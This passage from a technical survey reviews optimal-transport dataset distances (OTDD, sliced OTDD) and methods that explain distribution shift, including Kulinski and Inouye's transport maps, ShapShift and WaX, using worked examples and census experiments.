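Recent bounds mostly break the old terms into smaller ones. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) bounds the error of a model trained on several datasets and used on an unseen one. The bound holds out each training dataset in turn and splits the error on it into the error on the remaining datasets, a part due to changed class frequencies, and a part due to changed features. An engineer can measure or reduce these before deployment. The bound also contains a Lipschitz constant times the $W_1$ distance between the unseen data and a mixture of the training datasets, which is unknown until deployment data arrive.

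*Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) adds a term to the bound to account for chance in which training datasets were available. The term shrinks when the space of embeddings has a larger lower bound on its Ricci curvature, a geometric measure of how the space bends. This result can guide the design of embeddings, but it doesn't predict how a model will perform in a particular deployment.

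*Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) argues that theory has focused too much on aligning inputs, and that the divergence between joint distributions of inputs and labels is the better quantity. Flipped labels would show up in this divergence, but computing it requires labels from deployment.

*Sample Complexity of Transfer Learning* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies how many labelled deployment examples it takes to adapt an existing model. It assumes that the ideal deployment model is the old model with one transport map applied to its inputs and another to its outputs. If there are 10 features, and the deployment rule and data densities are each smooth to the first order, halving the error takes roughly 4,000 times as much data when training from scratch and 64 times as much when adapting. This gain depends on the ideal model having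 the assumed form.

Direct measurements of the gap between a Wasserstein bound and a model's actual error appear to be rare. The nearest evidence concerns transferability metrics, which are meant to predict how well knowledge from one task will carry over to another. Some of these metrics are distances between datasets. *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation of transferability metrics across hundreds of thousands of transfer scenarios. Their performance depended heavily on the choice of source models, datasets and evaluation protocol, and even minor changes in conditions could change which metric performed best.

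## Distances between labelled datasets

The bounds on deployment error measure how far the inputs have moved and leave everything about the deployment labels in λ. When both datasets have labels, an analyst can include them in the distance. This is usually done for transfer learning, in which an engineer trains a model on one dataset (pretraining) and then continues training it on a smaller dataset from the task of interest (fine-tuning). Engineers want to rank candidate pretraining datasets without training a model on each one.

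Comparing labelled datasets with optimal transport requires a distance between labels, which is hard to define. Subtracting one image from another gives a distance, but labels such as "dog" and "trouser" can't be subtracted, and two datasets may have no label names in common.

### The Optimal Transport Dataset Distance

Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, let each label stand for the inputs that carry it. Two labels are then close if their sets of inputs are close, and the Wasserstein distance can measure that. Write $\alpha_y$ for the distribution of training inputs with label $y$, and $\beta_{y'}$ for the distribution of deployment inputs with label $y'$. With squared distances, the cost of matching one labelled example with another is

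$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\lVert x-x'\rVert^2+W_2^2(\alpha_y,\beta_{y'}),$$

and the Optimal Transport Dataset Distance (OTDD) is the square root of the cheapest total:

$$\mathrm{OTDD}=\Big(\min_P\sum_{i,j}c\big((x_i,y_i),(x'_j,y'_j)\big)\,P_{ij}\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The calculation uses optimal transport twice, first between classes to compute the label costs and then between examples. It ignores label names, so the two datasets can have unrelated labels and different numbers of classes. The joint cost of Courty and colleagues does not allow this, because its loss function compares a training label with a prediction.

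For example, suppose the training and deployment inputs are the same four points, the corners of a square at $(0,0)$, $(0,2)$, $(2,0)$ and $(2,2)$. In training the label depends on feature 1, so the classes are the left pair and the right pair. In deployment it depends on feature 2, so the classes are the bottom pair and the top pair. The ordinary Wasserstein distance between the inputs is 0. The left pair can be matched to the bottom pair by leaving $(0,0)$ in place and moving $(0,2)$ to $(2,0)$, a squared distance of 8, or 4 on average. The other pairing also averages 4, and by symmetry so does every other combination of a training class and a deployment class. The label term therefore adds 4 to the squared distance for every match. Leaving each input where it is adds nothing more, so the minimum is 4 and the OTDD is its square root, 2.

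Solving a transport problem for every pair of classes is slow, so Alvarez-Melis and Fusi offer a shortcut that replaces each class with a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) of the same mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The distance between two Gaussians has a formula:

$$W_2^2=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\Big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\big(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

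The first term measures how far apart the class means are, and the second measures how much the classes differ in spread. In the square, the left pair has mean $(0,1)$ and the bottom pair has mean $(1,0)$, so the first term is 2. The left pair varies only in feature 2 and the bottom pair only in feature 1, so the second term is also 2. The total is 4, which equals the exact distance. The shortcut never gives more than the exact distance, and the two are equal whenever the classes are Gaussian.

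Computing the label costs exactly takes up to $n^5\log n$ steps for $n$ examples with $d$ features, while the Gaussian shortcut takes about $n^2d+d^3$. Doubling a large dataset multiplies the exact method's upper bound by more than 32 and the shortcut's step count by about 4. On small samples, the exact method can be faster. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi found the shortcut very close to the exact distance on samples of handwritten digits, but they warn that some datasets may be too far from Gaussian for it to be reliable.

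### The original experiments

The OTDD is useful for choosing a pretraining dataset only if nearer datasets make better starting points. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi tested this in four settings. The first used five image datasets: MNIST and USPS (handwritten digits), EMNIST (letters), KMNIST (Japanese characters) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They pretrained a small network on one dataset, fine-tuned its top three layers on another, and recorded how much pretraining reduced the test error compared with training on the second dataset alone.

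In the second setting they cropped, rotated or distorted MNIST and used each version as pretraining for USPS. In the third they varied the colours and brightness of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, before fine-tuning on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. In the fourth they used seven text collections, including news and product reviews. They measured distances between sentence embeddings from the language model BERT, and fine-tuned BERT first on all of one collection and then on 100 examples per class of another.

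| Setting | What varied | Rank correlation of distance with benefit | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, letters, clothing | 16 pairs of datasets | −0.59 | 0.02 |
| MNIST to USPS | 11 versions of MNIST | −0.85 | 0.001 |
| Tiny-ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | Versions of Tiny-ImageNet | −0.74 | 0.01 |
| Text | About 40 pairs of datasets | −0.59 | 0.00004 |

The results are all in the hoped-for direction. The EMNIST letters were the nearest dataset to MNIST, closer than the USPS digits, and EMNIST was also the best dataset to pretrain on for MNIST. Other distances are harder to believe. In the workshop version of the paper, Alvarez-Melis and Fusi list Fashion-MNIST as the nearest dataset to the USPS digits, at a distance of 1,100, with MNIST at 1,260.

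The p-values are probably too small, since the 16 image pairs reuse the same five collections and are not independent. In the Tiny-ImageNet setting, after the experimenters discarded versions with unstable results, all the accuracies lay between roughly 78.5% and 80.25%, so picking the nearest version instead of the farthest gained less than two points. The choice mattered more with text, where pretraining on the wrong collection often made results much worse.

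The reviewers who assessed the paper for NeurIPS 2020, which accepted it, mostly liked the idea but complained that the paper didn't compare the OTDD with anything simpler, such as the distance between class averages. One reviewer disagreed with calling a correlation strong when its p-value was 0.01 or 0.02. Another asked how to weight the input term against the label term, and later noted the authors' reply that dropping the input term made no difference to performance. However, the published version says the correlation needs both terms and the spread of each class.

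### The sliced version

*Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a distance called the s-OTDD, which avoids the large transport problem by reducing every labelled example to a single number. The optimal matching between two lists of numbers pairs the smallest with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on, so a computer only has to sort the lists.

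1. Draw a random direction $\theta$ and project every input onto it, which gives the number $\theta\cdot x$.
2. For each class, average $(\theta\cdot x)^k/k!$ over the inputs in the class. With $k=1$ this is the class's mean position along the direction, and higher powers reflect its spread and shape. The experiments use five such averages, with randomly drawn powers.
3. Add up the example's own projection and its class's averages, using random weights.
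4. Sort the resulting numbers in each dataset and compute the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance.
5. Repeat with thousands of random draws and average the results.

One possible draw for the square has direction $(1,0)$, one class average with $k=1$, and weights of 0.6 and 0.8. The class averages are 0 for left, 2 for right, and 1 for both bottom and top. The training examples become 0, 0, 2.8 and 2.8, and the deployment examples become 0.8, 0.8, 2 and 2. When both lists are sorted, each training number differs from the matching deployment number by 0.8, so the distance for this draw is 0.8, even though the inputs are identical.

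An exact solver for the OTDD needs time that grows roughly as $n^3$ and a cost matrix with $n^2$ entries, or 2.5 billion entries for two datasets of 50,000 examples. The time for the s-OTDD grows only slightly faster than $n$ and does not depend on the number of classes. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the other distances ran out of memory at around 30,000 examples, while the s-OTDD handled the full datasets. However, the s-OTDD has a random error that shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. Some of the experiments used 100,000 draws or more. The s-OTDD took about 15 hours to compare the altered versions of Tiny-ImageNet with CIFAR-10 using 50,000 examples from each dataset, while the exact OTDD took about 21 hours using 5,000.

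On random subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the s-OTDD followed the exact OTDD about as closely as the Gaussian shortcut did. *Slicing Wasserstein Over Wasserstein Via Functional Optimal Transport* (2025) proposes another fast variant, which followed the OTDD more closely than the s-OTDD did over 100 random splits, in a comparison that treated each dataset only as a collection of classes. *Busemann Functions in the Wasserstein Space* (2025) proposes a variant with almost the same running time as the s-OTDD. The two led to similar accuracy when used to reshape one dataset into extra training data for another.

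### What later tests found

Agreement with the OTDD matters only if the OTDD itself predicts transfer. Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of the original experiments. On the digit, letter and clothing images, the exact OTDD and the s-OTDD each had a rank correlation of about 0.4 with the accuracy lost by transferring instead of training on the full target dataset. The correlation is positive because they measured a loss. It is weaker than the original 0.59, though the outcome measures differ. On text, both distances had a linear correlation of 0.48, and the s-OTDD took about a tenth of the time. On the altered versions of Tiny-ImageNet, the correlation was −0.74 for the s-OTDD and −0.70 for the exact OTDD.

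Other groups obtained mixed results. *Generating Synthetic Datasets by Interpolating along Generalized Geodesics* (2023) reports that the correlation depends on how widely the candidates' distances vary, and that it is stronger among the candidates nearest to the target. Distance hardly mattered for USPS, where a model trained on only five examples per class already reached almost 81% and every pretraining set added about five points. *On Supernet Transfer Learning for Effective Task Adaptation* (2024) tested the OTDD on supernets, which are large networks that contain many smaller ones, and describes the correlation with performance as mild. Even among the ten datasets where it was highest, Kendall's rank correlation ranged from 0.16 to 0.48.

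The distance between two domains' average embeddings is a much simpler measure that ignores labels, but it is a serious competitor to the s-OTDD. In *RADAR*, Cadet, Nowak and Chin (2026) added data from one other domain to a target domain's own training data, for instance paintings to photographs, and measured how much accuracy improved. They then checked how well various distances ranked the added domains. The s-OTDD did worse than the simpler measure in seven of ten combinations of benchmark and embedding model, including all four that involved text. Its correlation with the actual gains was up to 0.27 weaker in those seven combinations and 0.24 to 0.38 stronger in the other three, so neither measure is reliably ahead. Cadet and colleagues were promoting a rival metric, and their domains all share the same classes, so the test doesn't measure the ability to compare unrelated labels.

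Some sliced distances don't use labels. *SOTAlign* (Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) trains small layers that connect an existing image model with an existing language model, using 10,000 captioned images and up to a million unpaired images and texts from other sources. To measure how far the unpaired data are from the paired data, it adds the sliced Wasserstein distance between the two sets of images to the distance between the two sets of texts. This sum had a correlation of −0.76 with the finished model's performance, so nearer data gave larger gains. An engineer could compute it before training to choose among data sources. Distant data were mostly useless in this setting but seldom harmful. Even with random embeddings, tested as an extreme case, performance stayed close to that of a model trained on the pairs alone.

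### Reading the coupling class by class

The OTDD also produces a coupling, which *Interpretable Distribution Shift Detection using Optimal Transport* (Hulkund, Fusi and colleagues, 2022) uses to find which classes a shift affects. The method adds up the weight that goes from each training class to each deployment class and puts the totals in a table. If the classes have changed little, nearly all the weight lies on the diagonal, with 3s matched to 3s and 4s to 4s. Weight off the diagonal marks a class that now resembles a different one. The analyst can then look at the pairs of examples in that cell, ranked by transport cost.

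In their first test, Hulkund and colleagues added random noise to the 1s in MNIST and left the other digits alone. The table matched the noisy 1s with clean 8s, and a classifier often mislabelled clean 8s as 1s. In the second test, the training data were daytime photographs of ten kinds of object. The deployment data were the same except that the bicycles were photographed at night. These bicycles matched daytime motorcycles, which the researchers suggest is because bicycles look darker at night.

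In both tests, the experimenters altered only one class, and the method identified it. Hulkund and colleagues call the results preliminary and leave open whether the paired images would give a domain expert real insight.

The table also has a weakness that follows from the rules for couplings. Suppose the ten digits are equally common and all the noisy 1s are matched with the old 8s. The new 8s have not changed, but the old 8s are already matched, so the new 8s have to be matched with the old 1s, the only digits left over. A shift in one class can therefore make an unaffected class look as if it had moved too, and the analyst has to examine the images to tell which one changed.

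### Ranking training sets and forecasting failure

The transfer experiments all measure a model after new training on data from the target task. In monitoring, the model is fixed, and we want to know how many mistakes it will make on deployment data. The square shows how different these two problems are. Suppose a fixed model classifies by feature 1 and gets every training example right.

| Deployment labels | OTDD | Error of the fixed model |
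|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0 | 0% |
| Left and right labels swapped | 0 | 100% |
| Label depends on feature 2 | 2 | 50% |

Swapping the label names leaves the OTDD at 0 because each class still contains the same inputs. This suits transfer learning, since fine-tuning quickly teaches a model the new names. But a fixed model that had classified every input correctly would now get them all wrong. The class-by-class table would reveal the swap, because all the weight would lie on pairs of classes with different names.

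The distance can also be large when the model's error does not change. In the earlier example of an unused feature that rises by 3, the input term and the label term are each at least 9, and the OTDD is $\sqrt{18}$, or about 4.2.

Alvarez-Melis and Fusi deliberately left the loss function and the type of model out of the OTDD. Wang and colleagues therefore list it among the measures that need only the two datasets, which an engineer can compute at any stage of training. This makes it convenient for choosing pretraining data before a model exists. But two models trained on the same data get the same distance, even if one performs well under the shift and the other does not.

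Ranking also requires less precision than forecasting. To choose among candidate datasets, an engineer needs only their order, and confusing two similar candidates does little harm. A forecast has to turn a distance into an error rate, and none of these experiments provides a conversion that would hold for a new pair of datasets. A rank correlation of 0.4 to 0.6 makes the OTDD a reasonable way to shorten a list of pretraining sets, preferably alongside the distance between average embeddings, which takes much less computation. The same correlation is weak grounds for deciding whether a deployed model is still safe to use.

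### Monitoring without deployment labels

The label term in the OTDD requires labelled deployment data, and as with λ, anyone who has such data can estimate the model's error directly. With 400 labelled examples and a true error rate of about 10%, counting the mistakes gives an estimate with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The Gaussian shortcut, applied to BERT embeddings with 768 features, must estimate a covariance matrix with 295,296 distinct entries for each class. The OTDD may still be a worthwhile use of the labels if the operator already knows that the error has risen and wants to find out which classes are responsible.

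An operator without labels could group the deployment examples by the model's predictions. The distance then depends on the model, because inputs that cross its decision boundary change groups. But in the third row of the table above, the predictions still split the square into left and right, so the distance computed from them is 0. The distance computed from the true labels is 2, and the model is wrong half the time. As with the joint cost of Courty and colleagues, a fixed model's predictions depend only on the inputs, so they cannot reveal a concept shift.

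Predicted labels can also hide the kind of shift that Hulkund and colleagues found. If a model mistakes noisy 1s for 8s, they join the group of predicted 8s. The table may then match 8s with 8s, and the only remaining sign of the shift is a rise in the number of predicted 8s. An operator could notice that by counting predictions, without using transport.

If the training data keeps its true labels while the deployment data uses predicted ones, the model's ordinary mistakes make the two sets of groups differ, so the distance will usually be above zero even when no shift has happened. The operator should first compute the distance between the training data and held-out training data with predicted labels, and use it as the baseline.

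Substitute labels cause less trouble when the question does not involve correct answers. *Proxy-FDA* (2025) uses the OTDD to measure how much a network's embeddings change during fine-tuning, and replaces the class labels with finer-grained pseudolabels, which a procedure generates instead of a person. The aim is to see how far groups of similar examples have drifted, which does not require true labels.

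## Explaining shifts in census data with simplified transport maps

The distance between two datasets is a single number that doesn't show what changed, and a class-by-class table shows which classes changed but not how. The full matching shows how each example moves, but with 10,000 training examples and 20 features, it consists of 10,000 moves of 20 numbers each, which is too many to read. Kulinski and Inouye therefore define an explanation of a shift as a transport map that is simple enough for a person to understand and that moves the training data approximately onto the deployment data.

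### Maps that move few features or few groups

As before, $\mu$ is the training distribution and $\nu$ the deployment distribution. $T_\#\mu$ is the training data after the map $T$ has moved them. The analyst picks a set $\Omega$ of maps that count as readable, and looks for the one that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[c(x,T(x))\big]+\gamma\,W_2^2\big(T_\#\mu,\nu\big).$$

The first term is the transport cost, and the second is the distance that remains between the transported data and the deployment data, weighted by $\gamma$. The objective penalizes this distance instead of requiring it to be zero because a simple map usually can't reproduce the deployment data exactly.

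The simplest readable map adds the same vector to every example, which amounts to the usual comparison of means. Kulinski and Inouye extend it in two ways. A k-sparse map changes at most $k$ features, which suits a shift confined to a few sensors in a network. A k-cluster map divides the examples into $k$ groups and moves each group by its own vector, which suits a population whose members react differently to the same event.

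Minimizing the objective directly would mean recomputing a Wasserstein distance at every step, so Kulinski and Inouye compute the optimal matching once, then penalize the squared distance between each moved training example and the example it was originally matched to. This pairing is a valid coupling but not necessarily an optimal one, so the average squared distance is at least as large as the $W_2^2$ it replaces.

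If the analyst cares only about the quality of the match, this version has simple solutions. A k-sparse map changes the $k$ features whose averages differ most. It either adds the difference in averages to every example or gives each example its partner's values for those features. For a k-cluster map, Kulinski and Inouye join each training example and its partner into one row and group similar rows with k-means. The map then moves each group of training examples by its average change. Clustering the two datasets separately could instead pair a large training group with a small deployment group.

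Their score for a map, PercentExplained, is the share of the squared Wasserstein distance that it removes:

$$\text{PercentExplained}=1-\frac{W_2^2(T_\#\mu,\nu)}{W_2^2(\mu,\nu)}.$$

A map that moves nothing scores 0%, and one that reproduces the deployment data exactly scores 100%. A map that makes the two datasets less alike scores below zero.

An invented example shows how the maps differ. A shop's training data has two groups of customers, aged 30 and 40, who all spend 5. In the deployment data, the groups are aged 31 and 41, and the younger customers spend 8 while the older ones spend 2. The optimal matching pairs young with young and old with old. The squared distance for each pair is $1^2+3^2=10$, so $W_2^2$ is 10.

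| Map | What the analyst reads | PercentExplained |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages | Everyone is a year older, spending is unchanged | 10% |
| 1-sparse, feature with the largest change in average | Everyone is a year older | 10% |
| 1-sparse, copying partners' spending | Only spending changed, by a different amount for each customer | 90% |
| 2-cluster | The young spend 3 more, the old spend 3 less, and all are a year older | 100% |

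The second row shows a weakness in Kulinski and Inouye's published method for k-sparse maps. The method chooses features by their difference in averages even when it then copies partners' values, so here it would pick age and miss spending. Their proof shows that the best choice for the copying version is the feature with the largest average squared change between partners, which is spending in this example.

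Raising $k$ improves the match but makes the explanation longer. On a dataset of 443 benign and 239 malignant breast tumours with nine features, shifting four features by their average difference explained 50% of the shift from benign to malignant. Shifting all nine this way explained nearly 80%. Giving each benign tumour all nine values of its malignant match explains 100%, but that explanation is just the full matching. Kulinski and Inouye leave the choice of $k$ to the operator and use it as a stand-in for readability. They didn't test whether people understand the maps.

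An operator who accepts a map with a PercentExplained of 85% also doesn't know what the other 15% contains. Other methods divide the Wasserstein distance among the features. Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2025), in *What is Different Between These Datasets?*, object that the cluster method describes only changes in cluster averages and needs two datasets of the same size. An analyst can make the sizes equal by discarding examples from the larger dataset. But if a group becomes more varied while its average stays the same, only a larger $k$ can reveal the change.

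### Men and women in the 1994 census

Kulinski and Inouye's main example uses the Adult Income dataset, taken from the 1994 United States census. They kept only age, years of education, and whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. They used men as the training data and women as the deployment data, so the shift is a difference between two groups at one moment. They imagine the user as a researcher planning a social programme to reduce gender inequality.

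Comparing the averages shows that women were about 20 percentage points less likely than men to earn more than $50,000. Shapley values for a classifier trained to tell men's records from women's also identify income as a main difference. Neither method shows where in the population the gap is widest.

For the k-cluster map, Kulinski and Inouye rescaled the features to have equal variance before clustering, and stopped at four groups because a fifth improved the match very little. In one group, middle-aged people with 12 years of education on the dataset's scale, nearly 100% of the men were high earners, compared with 38% of the women matched with them. They conclude that the income gap is concentrated among middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, and that the programme could focus on them. The bachelor's label is slightly off, because in the copy of the data published as *uci adult income*,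 code 12 is an associate degree and code 13 is a bachelor's.

The larger problem is the starting figure of nearly 100%. Not all middle-aged men with degrees earned more than $50,000. Income was one of the three features used for clustering, so this group probably consists of high-earning men. Some of the drop then follows from the matching. Suppose 30 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women are high earners, which is also a gap of 20 points. At most 10 of the 30 high-earning men can be matched to high-earning women, so a group made up of those 30 men must fall from 100% to 33% or less, even if the gap is the same at every age and level of education. The real gap may well be widest among educated people in middle age, but comparing men and women of the same age and education would test this without a transport map.

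Stein, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift*, found a related fault on the same dataset. Their k-cluster map from people with low incomes to people with high incomes reduced the Wasserstein distance by 87%, but partly by turning a mostly male group into a mostly female one. It changed the recorded sex of 24.5% of the people, which doesn't help a policymaker who wants to know how people could earn more. Among women alone, the distance fell by only 73.6%.

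One remedy is to divide the data into groups, here men and women, and optimize the PercentExplained of the worst-off group. With the same number of clusters, PercentExplained for women rose to 81.8%, while the overall figure fell only from 87% to 86.6%. In the main experiment on this dataset, the ordinary map scored only 25% overall and 6% for the worse-off sex, while the corrected map scored 24% and 22%. The 87% came from a subset of the data, so the method's score can vary widely depending on which records are used.

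Stein and colleagues also measured how stable the maps are. They altered 1% of the values of one feature at a time, recomputed the map, and compared how far the mapped data moved with how far the original data moved. On the census data, the mapped data moved about 78 times as far. One group's explanation switched from "three years younger" to "six years younger, and male instead of female". Optimizing for the worst-off group lowered the ratio only to about 67, so an analyst who plans to act on a map should recompute it on slightly altered data first.

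### Comments and images

For text, Kulinski and Inouye used online comments labeled for toxicity and for the groups they mention. The features are counts of about 30,000 individual words, so comparing averages gives a list of about 30,000 differences with no clear cutoff. A k-sparse map uses only $k$ words and shows how much of the shift they explain. For the shift from comments about women to comments about men, adding "man" and "men" and removing "woman" explained 10.8% when the map gave each comment the word counts of its matched partner. Making the same change to every comment explained 2.6%.

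With ten words, the copying version explained 16.8% of this shift and 12.3% of the shift from non-toxic to toxic comments about men. Kulinski and Inouye notice that "men" and "women" become rarer in the toxic comments and "man" more common, and suggest that toxic comments tend to target individuals. That may be right, but "people" also becomes more common, and almost 88% of the shift in comments about men is unexplained. The copying version scores higher, but its explanations are also harder to read, because the change in the listed words is different for every comment and has no short description.

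Single pixels mean little to a person, so for images Kulinski and Inouye mostly show examples. They trained an image-translation network called StarGAN on more than 400,000 patches of microscope slides from five hospitals, then paired patches from one hospital with versions redrawn in the style of another. The pairs show that each hospital stains its tissue with a characteristic strength and colour, which is a reason to vary the colours of the training images before using a model at a new hospital. StarGAN is not an optimal transport method and is not trained to find the least-cost map. It can also fail to reproduce some changes. On photographs of celebrities it could change hair colour but failed to make people with a fringe bald, and an operator who relied on the pairs could miss a change of that kind.

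In the earlier *Towards Explaining Image-Based Distribution Shifts*, Kulinski and Inouye tried a k-cluster map on embeddings of coloured handwritten digits. They had given the deployment images redder digits, darker backgrounds or both, so they set $k$ to three, and the clusters roughly separated the three cases. In the later paper they suspect that the result is readable only because they already knew how the images had changed.

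None of these maps involves a predictive model, so a 1-sparse map would score 100% on the example above, where the shift is a harmless rise in a feature the model doesn't use. The earlier paper leaves explaining why a model failed to future work, and identifies a need for test datasets whose true explanation is known.

### Explaining a change in average prediction

*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model's average prediction differs between training and deployment data, for example why a loan model now approves more applicants. The method attributes the difference to changes in the proportions of people in various subgroups, and it needs no matching.

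The subgroups come from a decision tree, a model that sorts each input through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches an endpoint, or leaf, with a fixed prediction. For example, the first question in a hypothetical loan model is whether the applicant has a job. Applicants without one get a score of 0.1. The second question, for those with a job, is whether they earn at least $50,000. Those who do get 0.9, and the rest get 0.3.

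Suppose the share of applicants with a job rises from 60% to 80%, and the share of employed applicants who earn at least $50,000 rises from 50% to 75%. The average score rises from 0.40 to 0.62. The tree's questions and scores are fixed, so the two shares account for the whole rise of 0.22. Changing only the employment share would have raised the average by 0.10, and changing only the income share would have raised it by 0.09. Averaging over both orders, as in the earlier Shapley example, attributes 0.115 of the rise to employment and 0.105 to income among the employed.

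Both factors are conditional proportions, each a share of the people who reach one question in the tree, and one can change without affecting the rest. Bewley and colleagues avoid using each subgroup's overall share because those shares must add up to 100%. Raising one therefore lowers others, and there are infinitely many ways to spread the reduction. In their small example, one way of spreading it gave credit to a subgroup whose share had not changed.

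For a model that combines many trees, ShapShift analyses each tree separately and adds a factor for the change in the model's average prediction within each leaf. The Shapley value of that factor, as a percentage of the total change, is the part that the tree leaves unexplained. ShapShift reports the tree with the smallest unexplained part. In a forest of 100 trees that predicted whether breast tumours were malignant, the unexplained part ranged from 0.4% to 31.2%, depending on the tree.

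For a neural network, ShapShift grows a new tree to stand in for it. It chooses the tree's questions to keep the network's average prediction within each leaf as similar as possible across the two datasets, giving more weight to leaves that hold more people. Ordinary stand-in trees are instead built to copy the network's predictions. On a diabetes dataset, a ten-leaf ShapShift tree left 8.1% of the change unexplained, compared with 73% for an ordinary stand-in.

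In one example from the census data, a tree's predicted rate of public health coverage rose from 29% to 35% between two arbitrary mixtures of states. ShapShift attributed 4.2 of the 6 percentage points to a single change, a drop from 78% to 29% in the share of people with disabilities who lived in Alaska.

### The test on 250 census shifts

Bewley and colleagues tested ShapShift on Folktables, a set of five prediction tasks built from more recent census data. The tasks are to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, has public health insurance, has moved house within a year, has a job, or commutes for more than 20 minutes. The data cover the 50 states and Puerto Rico for each year from 2014 to 2018, giving 255 datasets per task. Bewley and colleagues drew 50 random pairs of datasets, such as Texas in 2015 and Michigan in 2017, and used the same pairs for all five tasks, for a total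 of 250 shifts.

With eight-leaf trees, which have seven proportions, the unexplained part averaged less than 6% for every type of model. They then compared ShapShift with two adapted versions of Kulinski and Inouye's methods on small neural networks, again with seven factors for each method.

The adapted k-cluster method finds the matching, forms seven groups, and assigns each group the total change in prediction between its members and their partners. The adapted k-sparse method selects the seven features with the largest average squared change between partners. It then calculates Shapley values by swapping partners' feature values into the training examples, similar to an existing method that uses a coupling to attribute a change in performance.

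To measure faithfulness, Bewley and colleagues changed one factor at a time, recorded the average prediction, and correlated these averages with the credit each factor had received. A score of 1 means the credits are perfectly proportional to the effects.

| | ShapShift | Adapted k-cluster | Adapted k-sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median faithfulness | 0.998 | 0.875 | 0.755 |
| Running time relative to ShapShift | 1 | About 10 | About 10 |
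| Numbers needed to state the explanation | Usually 20 to 35 | Up to 301 | 7 |
| How one factor changes in the test | Reweighting people | Moving a group by its average change | Swapping in partners' values |

For some shifts, the faithfulness of the transport methods fell below zero, meaning the factors they credited most tended to have the least effect. The k-sparse version also left more of the change unexplained than ShapShift did. Its explanation is the shortest of the three, but it only names the features that mattered and doesn't describe how they changed.

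### How much the comparison settles

The running times are probably the most solid result. The transport methods have to match as many as 20,000 examples on each side before explaining the shift. ShapShift avoids this step, but its exact calculation becomes exponentially slower as the tree grows, so large trees need an approximation.

The faithfulness scores are harder to interpret because the last row of the table differs for each method. For ShapShift, the test reweights people until one proportion matches the other dataset. The Shapley calculation already includes the resulting average prediction, as the case where that proportion changes first. In the loan example, the test compares effects of 0.10 and 0.09 with credits of 0.115 and 0.105. A score near 1 therefore mainly shows that the proportions act almost independently, which is useful because each credit can then be interpreted on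 its own. But it does not confirm that the explanation gives the true cause of the shift.

A similar test applies to the k-sparse version, since its Shapley calculation also swaps one feature at a time. Its lower score suggests the swapped features interact more strongly. Swapping only some features can produce unrealistic people, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate, and a model's predictions for them may be erratic.

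The k-cluster version is at a further disadvantage because its credits come from predictions for real partners, while the test moves everyone in a group by the group's average change. Categories appear in the data as columns of zeros and ones, so if 30% of a group's members have partners who are out of work, each employed member gets an employment value of 0.7. A fairer test would apply the same intervention to all three methods, or use artificial shifts with known causes.

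Bewley and colleagues proposed the method that performed best and adapted the methods it outperformed, which Kulinski and Inouye had designed to describe data rather than predictions. The 250 shifts also reuse 50 pairs of states and years, so the very small p-values overstate the evidence. Each model was a network with one hidden layer, trained on data from both sides of its shift. It had therefore already seen the "deployment" data, labels included, so the test shows little about models given unfamiliar inputs.

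Even so, proportions seem the better description for this kind of data. Texas in 2015 and Michigan in 2017 contain different people, and a matching, unlike a proportion, suggests that individuals changed when only the mix did, as in the earlier example of a hospital that admits more patients with flu. A map is more useful when every example really does change, for instance when a faulty sensor starts to read 3 units too high. The map would give the size of the error, which is needed to correct it, while a tree might show only that the share of readings above some threshold had risen from 20% to 70%.

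ShapShift's tree for a neural network can also mislead, since it may credit a feature that the network doesn't use but that varies with one it does. Bewley and colleagues acknowledge this and add that finding out why a proportion changed requires knowledge of the field.

ShapShift's main limitation for predicting failure is that it explains average predictions, not errors. The loan model's average score rose from 0.40 to 0.62, which is correct if the new applicants are better risks. Conversely, a concept shift that leaves the applicants unchanged doesn't change the average prediction, so ShapShift has nothing to explain. Mistakes in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average.

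Bewley and colleagues note that the model-agnostic version can explain a change in the average of any single number computed from the data. That number could be the model's error on each example, but computing the error requires deployment labels. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* presents a method that searches for subgroups in which a model has become unacceptably worse because the inputs or the outcomes have shifted, then tests whether changes in particular variables account for the decline. This is closer to what the operator of a failing model wants to know, but detecting a change in outcomes also requires deployment labels.

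## Splitting a Wasserstein distance among features

*Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable* (Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon, 2025) introduces WaX, which keeps the full matching and gives each feature a share of the distance. The shares add up to the whole distance.

### Passing the distance back to the features

WaX works for a family of Wasserstein distances with two settings, $p$ and $q$:

$$W_p=\Big(\min_P\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,z_{ij}^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p},\qquad z_{ij}=\Big(\sum_f |x_{if}-y_{jf}|^q\Big)^{1/q}.$$

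$x_{if}$ is the value of feature $f$ in training example $i$, and $y_{jf}$ is its value in deployment example $j$. The setting $q$ controls how the differences in single features combine into one distance $z_{ij}$. This distance is the sum of the absolute differences when $q=1$, the Euclidean distance when $q=2$, and the largest absolute difference when $q=\infty$. A higher $p$ gives long moves more weight.

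The method has four steps.

1. Solve the transport problem and freeze the coupling, so that the $P_{ij}$ are fixed numbers from then on.
2. Rewrite the distance as a network with two layers. The first layer computes $z_{ij}$ for every pair, and the second combines these values into $W_p$. The network needs no training, and its output is exactly the distance.
3. Divide $W_p$ among the matched pairs.
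4. Divide each pair's share among the features.

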